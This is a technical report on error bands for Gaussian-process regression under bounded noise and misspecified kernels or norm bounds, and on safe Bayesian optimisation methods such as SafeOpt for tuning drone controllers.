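Every pair of f and ε that meets both original limits also meets the combined one. The relaxed problem therefore searches a larger set, and its maximum cannot be lower than the exact one. It has a closed-form solution, which looks like an ordinary GP band:

μ_s(x) + β_s σ_s(x), with β_s² = B² + E²/s² − yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y.

Here μ_s and σ_s are the GP mean and standard deviation with λ = s².

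The formula follows from two facts in earlier sections. Substituting εᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) turns the left-hand side of the combined limit into the kernel ridge regression score divided by s². This quantity has its minimum, yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y, at f = μ_s. For any candidate f, let g = f − μ_s. The quantity exceeds its minimum by ‖g‖² + Σᵢ g(xᵢ)²/s², so this sum is at most β_s². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used for the self-normalised band, |g(x)| is at most σ_s(x) times the square root of the same sum. Hence |f(x) − μ_s(x)| ≤ β_sσ_s(x).

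The exact upper edge is the lowest value of μ_s(x) + β_sσ_s(x) over all s, and the exact lower edge is the highest value of μ_s(x) − β_sσ_s(x). For one reading the energy limit is the same as a limit on that reading, so the earlier example (y₁ = 2, m = E = 0.5, B = 3) can serve again. At x = 1 the relaxed band is:

| s | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.17 | 5.57 |
| 0.38 | −1.16 | 3.28 |
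| 1 | −1.83 | 3.04 |
| 10 | −2.98 | 3.00 |
| Exact band | −1.16 | 3.00 |

The two edges need different values of s. The lower edge is best at about s = 0.38, while the upper edge keeps improving as s grows, because the reading does not affect it and a huge noise variance gives the reading almost no weight in the GP. Each row is a valid band, so a computer can try a few values of s and keep the best lower edge and the best upper edge. Unlike λ in a probabilistic band, s may depend on the measured values, because the inequality holds for every s at once.

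If the engineer knows only that |εᵢ| ≤ m, then E² = nm² is a valid but loose energy limit. With 1,000 readings and m = 0.01, it permits a single reading to be off by 0.32. The exact band for a limit on each reading is therefore at least as narrow as the band for this energy limit.

### What repeated measurements add

Suppose the engineer measures one drone setting n times, the norm bound is too loose to matter there, and the noise is independent and uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1. The three kinds of band then have roughly these half-widths at that setting:

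| Readings | Limit on each reading | Energy limit, E² = nm² | Probabilistic grid band, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.084 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.082 | 0.017 |

The probabilistic band (computed with 10⁴ grid points, as before) narrows in proportion to 1/√n, because independent errors with mean zero tend to cancel. But an energy limit allows all the errors to have the same sign. If the true value is c, the squared errors add up to n(ȳ − c)² + nV, where ȳ is the average of the readings and V is their variance. The limit nm² then allows any c within √(m² − V) of ȳ. As n grows, V settles near a fixed value, so the half-width levels off at 0.082.

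When the noise in each reading is at most m in size, the band depends on the highest and lowest readings instead of the average, because the true value must lie within m of both. Uniform noise often comes close to its limits, and two readings with noise near +m and −m determine the true value almost exactly. Scharnhorst and colleagues point out that this requires a tight m. If the noise never exceeded 0.05 but the engineer used m = 0.1, the half-width would stay at least 0.05 however many readings there were.

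Lahr and colleagues compared their energy band with the self-normalised band, at 99% confidence, in simulation. They drew 1,000 random functions of norm 1 on the interval from 0 to 4 and took up to 1,000 readings of each at random inputs. The noise was Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01, cut off at ±0.01, and the energy limit was E² = n·0.01². With few readings, the energy band was much narrower, and even the relaxed version with s fixed at 0.01 did well. After a certain number of readings, the energy band hardly improved, while the self-normalised band kept shrinking and ended up narrower.

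The inputs in this simulation never coincide, but neighbouring inputs have nearly the same function value, so the argument about repeated readings still applies. The test did not include the exact band for a limit on each reading, so it shows the weakness of an energy limit more than a weakness of worst-case bands in general. The probabilistic band also benefited from noise that was independent and had mean zero. Lahr and colleagues warn that its shrinking intervals may mislead if the noise does not have both properties.

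Their 2025 theory treats the noise as a fixed function of the input, so the noise can take only one value at each input. This rules out repeated measurements at exactly the same input. A follow-up paper instead gives each reading its own noise value.

### Several outputs and direction-dependent noise

*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) covers functions with several outputs and any number of limits of the form εᵀPⱼε ≤ Eⱼ², where each matrix Pⱼ describes an ellipsoid. Each limit has its own parameter sⱼ. As before, the method adds all the limits with weights 1/sⱼ², solves the relaxed problem in closed form and searches for the best parameters. Any choice of the sⱼ again gives a valid band.

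A separate noise limit on each reading is the special case with one parameter per reading. The exact band of Scharnhorst and colleagues is therefore also a GP band. In its model, each reading has its own noise variance, and these variances are chosen separately for each edge of the band at each x. Any point in the search where the slope is zero is a global minimum.

The example is a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The unknown function maps the tilt angle to two components of the quadrotor's acceleration in its own frame. Wind disturbs the measurements by up to 4.0 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, so the possible disturbances form a flat ellipse. This ellipse turns relative to the quadrotor as it tilts. Methods that need the same limit for every reading have to use 4.0 in all directions.

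Lahr and colleagues measured the excess width of each band on a scale where 0 is the exact band and 1 is the band before any data. The averages and mean computing times were:

| Method | Excess, 100 measurements | Time | Excess, 1,000 measurements | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, elliptical limit | 0 | 0.66 s | 0 | 303 s |
| Search over the sⱼ, 100 steps | 0.00 | 1.5 s | 0.15 | 5.1 s |
| Scharnhorst and colleagues, single limit | 0.22 | 0.02 s | 0.19 | 2.7 s |
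| Reed and colleagues, deterministic | 0.70 | 0.01 s | 0.71 | 0.05 s |

The excess of about 0.2 in the third row comes from the shape of the noise limit. The closed-form band is fast to compute but keeps most of the initial uncertainty, and at some inputs it was wider than the norm bound alone. With 1,000 measurements, the search had not converged after 100 steps, since more than 95% of the best sⱼ were infinite. An infinite sⱼ means that measurement j does not affect the edge of the band, so the edge depends almost entirely on a few measurements near the limits of what the noise allows.

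### Bounded noise with mean zero

Between the worst case and the fully probabilistic setting lies noise that is bounded, independent and zero on average. For this case Reed and colleagues keep the first term of their half-width and replace the second by Hoeffding's inequality:

σ(x)·√(B² − c′) + m‖w(x)‖·√(2 ln(2/δ)).

With 100 equal weights of 0.01 and m = 0.1, the noise term is 0.1 in the deterministic band and 0.027 in this one for δ = 0.05.

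Reed and colleagues compared the bands on several simulated systems. For a linear system with two outputs, 100 readings and m = 0.1, the sum of the two outputs' half-widths averaged 0.84 for the deterministic band, 0.50 for the probabilistic one and 5.7 for the self-normalised one. The last figure is too high because they replaced ln det(I + K/λ) with the much larger (n − 1)/λ (for a kernel with maximum 1), which makes the band much wider when λ is small. At λ = 0.0004 they obtained 44.7, whereas the actual determinant would give at most 2.7.

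Their main application is to certify that a system with unknown dynamics stays in a safe region. The next state is f(x) plus bounded random noise, where x is the current state. A *stochastic barrier function* b assigns a number to every state. It is never negative, is at most a in the region where the system starts, and is at least 1 wherever the system is unsafe. Within the safe region, its expected value may rise by at most r per step. The probability of staying safe for N steps is then at least

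1 − (a + rN),

by an argument like the one about the gambler's fortune. Since f is unknown, the condition on r must hold for every next state that the error band allows. Reed and colleagues split the safe region into small cells and checked each cell with the largest half-width in it. They used a kernel with a neural network inside, and took over the norm bound from an ordinary kernel.

The table lists the certified probabilities for a single step. The last column uses an earlier deterministic band by Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), which is the relaxed energy band with s fixed at m.

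| System | Probabilistic band | Deterministic band | Earlier deterministic band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.999 | 0.923 | 0.499 |
| Linear system with four states | 0.999 | 0.827 | 0.749 |

Small differences in r matter over longer horizons. Over ten steps of the pendulum, the probabilistic band still certifies 99.9%. The deterministic band has r = 0.077, so its guarantee falls to 23%, and the earlier band gives no guarantee.

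The figures in the first column depend on the band being correct, and Reed and colleagues state 95% confidence that it is. Their proof does not support that number, because it gives only pointwise coverage and the certificate needs uniform coverage. Taking the largest half-width in each cell does not make the coverage uniform. Teutsch and colleagues also note that the bound is not uniform.

The grid construction for bounded noise would fix this problem. With 10⁴ grid points and δ = 0.05, it raises the multiplier of m‖w(x)‖ from 2.7 to 5.2, which roughly doubles the noise term, and adds a small gap term. δ must also be shared among the system's outputs. Only recomputing the barrier would show how much of the 99.9% remains. The certificates from the deterministic band do not need this correction, because that band holds at every state at once.

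## What happens when the kernel or the norm bound is wrong or unknown

The bands for a fixed function all assume a known kernel and a known bound B on the function's RKHS norm. Teutsch and colleagues make this assumption, as do six earlier works they cite. An engineer can estimate a noise limit on a test bench, but no comparable test exists for an RKHS norm.

### Why B is hard to set

For a stationary kernel, which depends only on the difference x − x', a formula shows what the norm measures. The Fourier transform f̂(ω) splits a function into waves, where ω is the number of oscillations per unit of distance. If k̂ is the Fourier transform of the kernel, then

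‖f‖² = ∫ |f̂(ω)|² / k̂(ω) dω.

(On a limited domain, the norm is the smallest value that this formula gives for any extension of f to the whole space.) The transform of a smooth kernel is tiny at high frequencies, so dividing by it makes fast oscillations expensive. For the squared-exponential kernel in one dimension, k̂(ω) = √(2π)·ℓ·exp(−2π²ℓ²ω²). Compared with a very slow wave of the same height, a faster wave increases the norm by these factors:

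| Period of the wave | Factor on the norm |
|---|---|
| 4 length-scales | 1.9 |
| 2 length-scales | 12 |
| 1 length-scale | 19,000 |

Suppose the drone's clearance varies slowly by a metre or two, with an added ripple a thousandth as high. The ripple contributes about 19 times as much to the norm as the slow variation if its period is one length-scale, and about 5,000 times as much if its period is 0.8 length-scales. The distance sensor would not detect such a ripple, and a limit on the slope of the clearance function would hardly restrict it.

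Fiedler, Menn and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that gives a numerical value from what engineers realistically know. The Fourier formula, and a similar series for continuous kernels on compact domains, help with intuition but require knowing the whole function. Other formulas use function values at finitely many inputs, but the values must be exact, and in numerical use these formulas generally give only lower bounds on the norm.

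There is an exception for a very rough kernel. For k(x, x') = exp(−|x − x'|/ℓ) on an interval from a to b, the norm is

‖f‖² = ½(f(a)² + f(b)²) + (1/(2ℓ)) ∫ f(x)² dx + (ℓ/2) ∫ f'(x)² dx,

so limits on the size and slope of f do give a bound. If |f| ≤ 2 and |f'| ≤ 1 on an interval of length 4, and ℓ = 1, then B = 3.7 is enough. But the resulting band is poor. At a distance of 0.1 from a single exact reading, Bσ is 1.6, while the slope limit alone shows that f has changed by at most 0.1. Smoother kernels, or more input dimensions, require limits on higher derivatives, which engineers seldom have.

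Fiedler, Menn and colleagues suggest that the problem has received little attention because most kernel methods, such as support vector machines, never use the value of the norm bound B. The theory behind these methods only requires the target function to lie in a suitable space. A safety algorithm, however, has to compute with B from its first experiment, before any tuning.

Choosing a huge B does not solve the problem either, because the algorithm may then be unable to certify any new input, and it is unclear how large B would need to be. In the ripple example, a 100-fold margin would cover the ripple with a period of one length-scale but not the ripple with a slightly shorter period. Too small a B leads to unsafe experiments in simulation, so Fiedler, Menn and colleagues replace it with a limit on the slope. The next section covers both the simulations and the slope limit.

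### What measurements reveal about the norm

Exact readings do give a lower bound on ‖f‖, since p, the function of smallest norm through them, never has a larger norm than f. In the last section's example with readings of 2 and 1, ‖p‖ is 2.02, which rules out B = 2.

No finite number of readings gives an upper bound on the norm of f without further assumptions. The earlier function v is zero at every data point, so adding any multiple of it to f leaves all the readings unchanged, and a large enough multiple makes the norm arbitrarily large.

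*Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) calls finding a reliable but not overly conservative upper bound an open problem, and mentions multiplying the norm of p by a safety factor greater than 1. For the function of norm 3 that vanished at both data points, p is zero, so no safety factor helps. With noisy readings, the norm of p is not even a lower bound, because p also fits the noise. If the noise has a known limit, a valid lower bound is the smallest norm among all functions that are within that limit of every reading.

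A more refined approach is to track how the estimates change as data accumulate. The norm of p rises as exact readings are added. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) uses the observed convergence of the approximation error to estimate the norm of f or an upper bound on it. This extrapolation assumes that the trend continues at scales finer than the data spacing. The ripple in the drone example would violate that assumption if the readings were too far apart to show it.

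### A length-scale that is too short

Users usually have to choose the length-scale as well. Let ℓ₀ be the length-scale of the kernel for which the bound ‖f‖ ≤ B holds, and let the model use a shorter length-scale ℓ. For squared-exponential and Matérn kernels in d dimensions, the transform has the form

k̂_ℓ(ω) = ℓᵈ κ(ℓ‖ω‖),

where the function κ never increases. Because ℓ is shorter than ℓ₀, κ(ℓ‖ω‖) is at least κ(ℓ₀‖ω‖), and therefore

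1/k̂_ℓ(ω) ≤ (ℓ₀/ℓ)ᵈ / k̂_ℓ₀(ω).

Inserting this into the Fourier formula gives

‖f‖_ℓ ≤ (ℓ₀/ℓ)^(d/2) · ‖f‖_ℓ₀,

where the subscript shows which kernel defines the norm. The model's function space therefore still contains f, but the norm of f may be larger there.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe state that the self-normalised band holds without change in this case. Their argument requires that a function's norm never increases when moving from one space to the other, but it can increase. For example, a single bump with length-scale 0.5 has norm 1 under its own kernel and 1.36 under a kernel with length-scale 0.2. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, use a lemma by Bull (2011) that bounds this increase. With a separate length-scale for each coordinate, the squared norm grows by at most a factor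 of the product of the ratios of true to chosen length-scales.

The unchanged band can fail to contain the function even without noise. One example has ten input dimensions, ℓ₀ = 0.5, ℓ = 0.2 and exact readings 1/3 either side of the centre along each axis. For some function of norm B under the true kernel, the prediction at the centre is then off by 0.90B, while the half-width Bσ is only 0.64B.

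The band holds if the user replaces B by B·(ℓ₀/ℓ)^(d/2). In one dimension, with length-scales of 0.5 and 0.2, this raises B from 2 to 3.2. In ten dimensions, the same mismatch multiplies B by 98. The ten-dimensional example needed a factor of only 1.4, so the correction may be far larger than necessary, but it is the one the argument supports for all functions. If the user's B already bounds the norm under the model's kernel, no correction is necessary.

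Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe tested this kind of mismatch in one dimension, with the same two length-scales, and saw no violations. The test is weak evidence that the band holds without the correction, because β was at least 4.2 and the correction would have added only 1.2 to it.

### A length-scale that is too long

If the model's length-scale is longer than the true one, no such factor exists. For the squared-exponential kernel, the ratio of the true kernel's Fourier transform to the model's grows without limit as the frequency increases, so f may have an infinite norm under the model's kernel. Even a single squared-exponential bump has an infinite norm when the model's length-scale is at least √2 times the bump's. When the norm is infinite, there is no valid B to use in the proof.

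Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe tested this case with 50 functions from the space with length-scale 0.2 and a model with length-scale 0.5. The table shows for how many functions the band failed in more than the permitted share of the 10,000 data sets:

| δ | Permitted failures per function | Functions above the limit | Average β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2 of 50 | 3.88 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 6 of 50 | 4.16 |
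| 0.001 | 10 | 12 of 50 | 4.41 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 13 of 50 | 4.64 |

Reducing δ makes the failure more visible, because the permitted number of misses falls a thousandfold while the band's scaling factor grows by only 20%. β was also smaller than with the short length-scale, which gave 4.20 for δ = 0.1. A longer length-scale makes the readings look more redundant, which reduces the determinant in β, and it usually reduces σ(x) too.

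These values of β lack the factor 1/√λ discussed earlier. With λ = 0.5, the corrected β would be at least 4.7 for δ = 0.1 and 5.7 for δ = 0.0001, so some of the violations might disappear. The band also does not necessarily fail when the norm is infinite, since none of the test functions built from weighted kernel bumps exceeded its limit.

### A band that allows for a wrong kernel

They also derived a band for the case where the true kernel k̃ differs from the model's kernel k by at most ε at any pair of inputs. Its half-width is

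β̃·√(σ²(x) + S²(x)) + C(x)·‖y‖.

The factor β̃ is the usual β with λ + nε in place of λ, where n is the number of readings. The explicit expressions S²(x) and C(x) account for the wrong kernel's effect on the variance and the prediction. The last term grows with the measured values, so the band stays wide even where σ(x) is zero.

In the experiment with length-scales 0.2 and 0.5, this band contained every function in every data set. Its average width was 95.0 for δ = 0.1 and 97.5 for δ = 0.0001. The functions had a norm of 2, so the user knows before taking any reading that they lie between −2 and 2. The band is about 24 times as wide as that interval, so it cannot be used to certify anything beyond what the norm bound already guarantees.

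The test was hard for a method intended for small kernel errors, because two squared-exponential kernels with these length-scales differ by up to 0.59, where each kernel's maximum is 1. The band also needs a valid ε, so the user must know roughly what the true kernel is, as well as a B for that kernel. A user who knows this much can often do better by choosing the shortest plausible length-scale and correcting B. In this example, a model with length-scale 0.2 would have been exactly right.

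### A range of length-scales instead of one

Users often fit the length-scales to the data. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes the typical procedure as maximising the marginal likelihood (the probability density of the readings under the model) and then keeping the result fixed when computing the error bound. With few readings, both short and long length-scales may fit the data well, and Capone and colleagues warn that the best-fitting one can then be too long.

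They work out which length-scales are plausible and build a band that covers all of them. This requires a prior distribution over the length-scales, and the true function has to be a draw from a GP whose length-scales come from that prior. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution over the length-scales. The user picks a lower limit ℓ' and an upper limit ℓ'' that enclose the true length-scale with posterior probability 1 − δ. In one dimension, the half-width around the prediction is

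√(ℓ''/ℓ')·(β_max + 2‖y‖/√λ)·σ_ℓ'(x),

where σ_ℓ' is the standard deviation for the shortest plausible length-scale and β_max is the largest scaling factor needed anywhere in the range. If the band for a known length-scale fails with probability at most ρ, this one holds with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ρ).

The term 2‖y‖/√λ covers the difference between predictions made with different length-scales, and it is very large. For 100 readings of typical size 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it is 200. Capone and colleagues therefore did not use the proven factor in their experiments. They used a band of √2 standard deviations, computed with the shortest plausible length-scales, and counted how many held-out readings fell outside:

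| Data set and number of training points | Shortest plausible length-scales | Best-fitting length-scales | Average over length-scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| Mauna Loa CO₂ record, 50 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |

The results are good evidence that fitted length-scales can produce badly overconfident bands and that shorter length-scales help. They do not test the theorem, whose band would have been far wider, and a count over test points does not measure uniform coverage.

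Two changes would bring the proven band closer to practical use. Capone and colleagues note that the user can compute the predictions for different length-scales and put a valid bound on their actual difference in place of the large term. They also observed in their experiments that the factor √(ℓ''/ℓ') was unnecessary for the squared-exponential kernel. This holds in general. A squared-exponential kernel with a shorter length-scale equals the one with the longer length-scale multiplied by a third squared-exponential kernel, and by the Schur product theorem such a multiplication never reduces the posterior variance. For this kernel, a half-width of

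β_max·σ_ℓ'(x) + the largest difference between the predictions at x

is therefore enough, provided the largest difference covers every length-scale in the range and not just a few trial values.

The remaining assumption is the Bayesian one. As with the earlier band for functions drawn from the prior, the guarantee holds only on average, here over length-scales as well. Capone and colleagues see no direct equivalent for a fixed function with a norm bound. As with the norm, the difficulty is that a fixed function can have fine structure that the readings do not show.

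### Estimating the norm from random functions

Another group of methods keeps the kernel fixed and estimates B. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, let a computer generate many random functions that agree with the readings up to noise. Each one is a weighted sum of kernel bumps. The readings determine the weights of the bumps at the measured inputs, and the other bumps get random positions and random weights between −ᾱ and ᾱ. The computer knows the norm of every such function. It averages these norms over q functions and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality,

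(largest possible norm − smallest possible norm)·√(ln(2/δ)/(2q)),

to obtain a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. In an example with a true norm of 1, the bound was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

This type of guarantee is called *probably approximately correct*. Here the probability concerns only the average norm of the random functions, which a computer can estimate to any desired precision. Applying the guarantee to the real system requires assuming that this average is at least the norm of f. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, the readings are few and ᾱ is too small.

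Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replace this assumption with another. Given the readings, the norm of f and the norms of the random functions must be independent draws from the same distribution. The computer generates m random functions, sorts them by norm, discards the r largest and uses the largest remaining norm as B. The number r has to satisfy

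Σᵢ₌₀ʳ C(m, i)·γⁱ·(1 − γ)ᵐ⁻ⁱ ≤ κ,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i functions out of m. With confidence 1 − κ, the probability that B is too small is then at most γ. In the experiments m was 1,000, γ was 0.1 and κ was 0.01, which allows the computer to discard just under 80 functions.

A γ of 0.1 is a large risk for a safety guarantee. With δ = 0.01 for the band, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is only 89%. Lowering γ to 0.001 takes little computation, since about 6,600 random functions are enough. The method also keeps the smallest estimate obtained so far during a run. This smallest estimate can be more likely to be too low than the estimate from any given iteration, so a cautious user would divide γ among the iterations.

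These refinements matter less than whether the norm of f really behaves like another draw. With exact readings, the norm of a random function g splits in the same way as the norm of f,

‖g‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖g − p‖².

The readings determine ‖p‖ but contain no information about the size of f − p. The size of g − p depends on ᾱ and on how many random bumps the user adds. Halving ᾱ halves ‖g − p‖ exactly, even though the real system has not changed. The estimated B therefore combines a measured lower bound, ‖p‖, with an amount of hidden structure that the user has chosen.

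Control problems give a specific reason to doubt the assumption. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a constant at every step. With a constant of 0.9999, the state slowly returns to zero, but with 1.0001 it grows exponentially, so the performance changes sharply across the stability limit. Random functions with evenly scattered bumps are about equally rough everywhere. A real performance function, however, may be gentle where the controller is stable and steep beyond that region, and a safe algorithm collects readings only on the gentle side. To address this, the paper estimates separate norms on small cubes around the readings, but cubes near the stability limit can still include the steep part.

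The reported test favoured the method, so it does not settle the matter. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues generated 200 functions and found that B was too small for two of them, well within the permitted 10%. But these functions, like the random functions used for the estimate, were sums of randomly placed kernel bumps, and their norms were at most 10. Those used for the estimate had 500 bumps with weights between −1 and 1, which gives a typical norm of √(500/3), or about 13, before any readings are taken into account.

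They acknowledge that the assumption amounts to being able to sample from nature's distribution of functions, and that the method effectively places a prior on f. The method is still more informative than guessing B once and never revising it, because it updates its estimate from the readings. For a hard safety requirement, though, the engineer has to justify the number of bumps and the value of ᾱ instead of B, and neither is easier than B to derive from the physics of a drone.

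### Adjusting the band after each violation

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) requires neither a correct kernel nor a norm bound. Its algorithm widens the band after an unsafe experiment and narrows it after safe ones. This guarantees that at most a fraction α of the experiments in a run are unsafe, for any α above zero that the user chooses.

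With exact readings, the algorithm keeps a running score z. After each experiment it updates the score to

z + η·(u − a),

where u is 1 if the experiment was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is a step size and a is an internal target slightly different from α. The score determines β as if the GP model were correct. A score of 0.5 gives the β at which a normal variable lies within β standard deviations half the time, or 0.67, and a score of 0.95 gives 1.96. At a score of 1 or more, β is infinite, and the algorithm may use only settings that the user already knows to be safe.

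The proof follows from this last rule. A score of 1 or more cannot rise further, because the next experiment is certain to be safe. One violation adds at most η(1 − a), so the score never reaches 1 + η(1 − a). Each violation raises the score, so a limit on the score limits the number of violations. With z₁ as the starting score and T as the number of experiments, setting

a = (Tα − 1 − (1 − z₁)/η)/(T − 1)

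makes the limit on the violation rate exactly α. Nothing in this argument depends on the shape of the constraint function, so a wrong length-scale affects how well the algorithm optimises but not the guarantee. The user does have to supply at least one setting that is certain to be safe. If the readings are noisy, the algorithm also needs a known limit on the tail of the noise, and the violation rate stays below α only with a chosen probability.

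The band in this method has no coverage guarantee. When the score falls to zero, so does β, and the algorithm relies on the prediction with no safety margin. It corrects itself only after a violation. With α = 0.1 and 30 experiments, it may make three unsafe choices. That may be acceptable for scheduling a wireless network, where a violation means a period of poor service, but the first violation may destroy a drone flying near an obstacle.

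## Choosing experiments that stay safe while learning

If the first violation can destroy the drone, an algorithm has to certify each experiment before running it. The best-known method for this is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It searches for the input with the highest value of f, and every input it tries on the way has to satisfy f(x) ≥ h. The user supplies a finite list of candidate inputs, a kernel, a scaling factor β and at least one input that is certainly safe. The user also supplies a Lipschitz constant L, which limits the slope of f:

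|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L·d(x, x') for all inputs x and x',

where d(x, x') is the distance between the inputs.

### One round of SafeOpt

In round t, the algorithm goes through five steps:

1. It computes the band μ(x) ± βσ(x) from all readings so far and intersects it with the bands from earlier rounds. Call the edges of this intersection lowₜ(x) and upₜ(x). At the initial inputs, the lower edge starts at h, because the user vouches for them.
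2. It enlarges the safe set. An input x' belongs to the new safe set if some input x in the previous one satisfies lowₜ(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h.
3. It finds the possible maximisers. These are the safe inputs whose upper edge is at least as high as the highest lower edge in the safe set.
4. It finds the possible expanders. These are the safe inputs x with upₜ(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h for some x' outside the safe set.
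5. Among the possible maximisers and expanders, it picks the input with the widest band, runs the experiment there and adds the reading to the GP.

Suppose L = 2 and h = 0.6, and the band at a safe input x runs from 1.0 to 1.4. The lower edge certifies every input within (1.0 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2 of x. If further readings raised the lower edge to 1.4, this distance would grow to 0.4, so x is a possible expander if any uncertified input lies within 0.4 of it. It is also a possible maximiser unless another safe input has a lower edge above 1.4.

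Expanders matter because reaching a better region may require sampling mediocre inputs first. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always picks the safe input with the highest upper edge. In simulations with 100 random functions, the simpler rule sometimes did not sample inputs just above the threshold and got stuck at a local optimum.

SafeOpt cannot reach every good input either. If a better region lies beyond a wide stretch of unsafe inputs, no safe algorithm can get there from the initial inputs. Sui and colleagues therefore compare the result with the best *reachable* input, the best one that repeated safe steps could certify. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all experiments are safe and the algorithm eventually comes within any chosen distance ε of the best reachable value. The safety guarantee applies from the first experiment, but the guarantee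 of coming within ε may hold only after a very large number of experiments. For 100 reachable inputs, ε = 0.1, noise of 0.1, k(x, x) = 1 and δ = 0.01, their formula gives more than ten trillion.

### Why every certified input is safe

The proof is an induction over the rounds. Assume that the slope limit is correct and that the band contains f at every input in every round, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. The initial inputs are safe by assumption. Now suppose that the safe set of round t − 1 contains only safe inputs, and take any x' in the safe set of round t. By step 2, the previous safe set contains an x with

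h ≤ lowₜ(x) − L·d(x, x')

 ≤ f(x) − L·d(x, x')  **(uniform coverage over inputs and time)**

 ≤ f(x')  (slope limit).

Hence x' is safe too, and so is every input that the algorithm ever uses.

The marked step needs coverage at all inputs because of the selection effect, and at all times because of the intersection in step 1. The value lowₜ(x) is the highest lower edge from any round so far. If the band was too high at x in round 3, that error stays in lowₜ(x) in every later round, even after new readings correct the prediction.

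Intersecting the bands also lets the user detect some errors. If the bands from two rounds do not overlap at some input, at least one of them missed f there. Both bands can miss f even where they overlap.

### Several constraints on a quadrotor

In SafeOpt, the quantity to maximise is also the one that must stay above the threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues separated the two in a variant called SafeOpt-MC, which allows any number of constraints. Each constraint function has its own band, and an input joins the safe set only if it passes the test for every constraint. The safe input x used in the test may differ from one constraint to the next. The same proof works if all the bands hold at the same time. To ensure that they do, Berkenkamp and colleagues treat the functions as a single function with the constraint's number as an extra input, and choose one β for all of them.

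Their flights showed why separate constraints are useful. When they tuned a nonlinear position controller with a threshold on tracking error alone, the algorithm moved towards very aggressive settings that amplified the measurement noise, and the tuning ended in a serious crash. They attribute the crash to the constraint, because a small tracking error does not imply a safe flight. A band can protect the drone only against dangers that the user has written into a constraint. After they added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the angular velocity, the algorithm stopped expanding before it violated a constraint.

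Berkenkamp and colleagues also dropped the Lipschitz constant in their practical version. They argue that a wrong value makes the algorithm either too cautious or unsafe, and that the kernel already describes how smooth the function is. Their version certifies an input as safe directly whenever μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h for every constraint. The safety guarantee then follows from the three-line argument at the start of the report, but there is no longer a proof that the algorithm explores everything it could reach.

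### One decision with two values of β

Suppose the model predicts μ = 1.0 with σ = 0.1 at an untested setting, and the threshold is 0.6. With β = 2, the lower edge is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the algorithm may fly with this setting. Raising β to 4.45, the uncorrected average from Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe for δ = 0.01, lowers the edge to 1.0 − 0.445 = 0.555, which rules the setting out.

A refused setting can still be certified later. If μ stays at 1.0, the setting passes with β = 4.45 once σ falls below 0.09. The algorithm is not allowed to measure at the refused setting, so it has to reduce σ there by measuring at certified neighbours. With a squared-exponential kernel and k(x, x) = 1, an exact reading at a single neighbour brings σ below 0.09 only within 0.09 length-scales of that neighbour. With β = 2, a σ of 0.2 is enough, and the distance is 0.20 length-scales. The algorithm therefore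 takes steps less than half as long with the wider band, and a run of 30 flights may end before it has left the neighbourhood of the first setting.

### Fixing β in advance

Most users avoid this slowdown by setting β to a constant. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues found published work that set β to 2, 3 or 4, and knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a proven factor.

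There was a good reason for this at first. The factor in the original SafeOpt paper is

√(2B + 300γ·ln³(t/δ)),

where B limits the squared norm and γ is the maximum information gain. With δ = 0.01 and a γ of only 1, it exceeds 300 at the tenth experiment. A band of 300 standard deviations certifies practically nothing, so anyone who wanted to run the algorithm had to choose a smaller number. The later, computable factors have weakened this argument considerably.

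The other argument is that the experiments worked. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned two controller gains on a real quadrotor with β = 2. They deliberately included settings that were certain to cause a crash among the 10,000 candidates. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with a setting that makes the vehicle unstable, whereas their algorithm completed 30 experiments without going below the threshold. They also recommend short length-scales and a large prior variance when in doubt, so the kernel may provide some of the caution missing from β.

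Still, one run without a violation is weak evidence of a low failure rate, because an algorithm that fails in one run out of ten would produce such a run 90% of the time. An engineer would need about 300 independent runs without a violation to support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Stenger and colleagues also mention safety violations in practice that resulted from wrong GP parameters.

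According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, a fixed β roughly bounds the failure probability per experiment instead of over the whole run. If the model is correct, the true value at a given input lies below μ − 2σ with probability 2.3%. Thirty experiments at inputs that only just pass the test would then have about a 50% chance of at least one violation, assuming independent errors. Experiments well inside the safe set carry much less risk. Proven guarantees can have the same limitation. The safety theorem for the 2026 method of Tokmak and colleagues applies to each iteration, so the user has to add up the permitted risks over the run.

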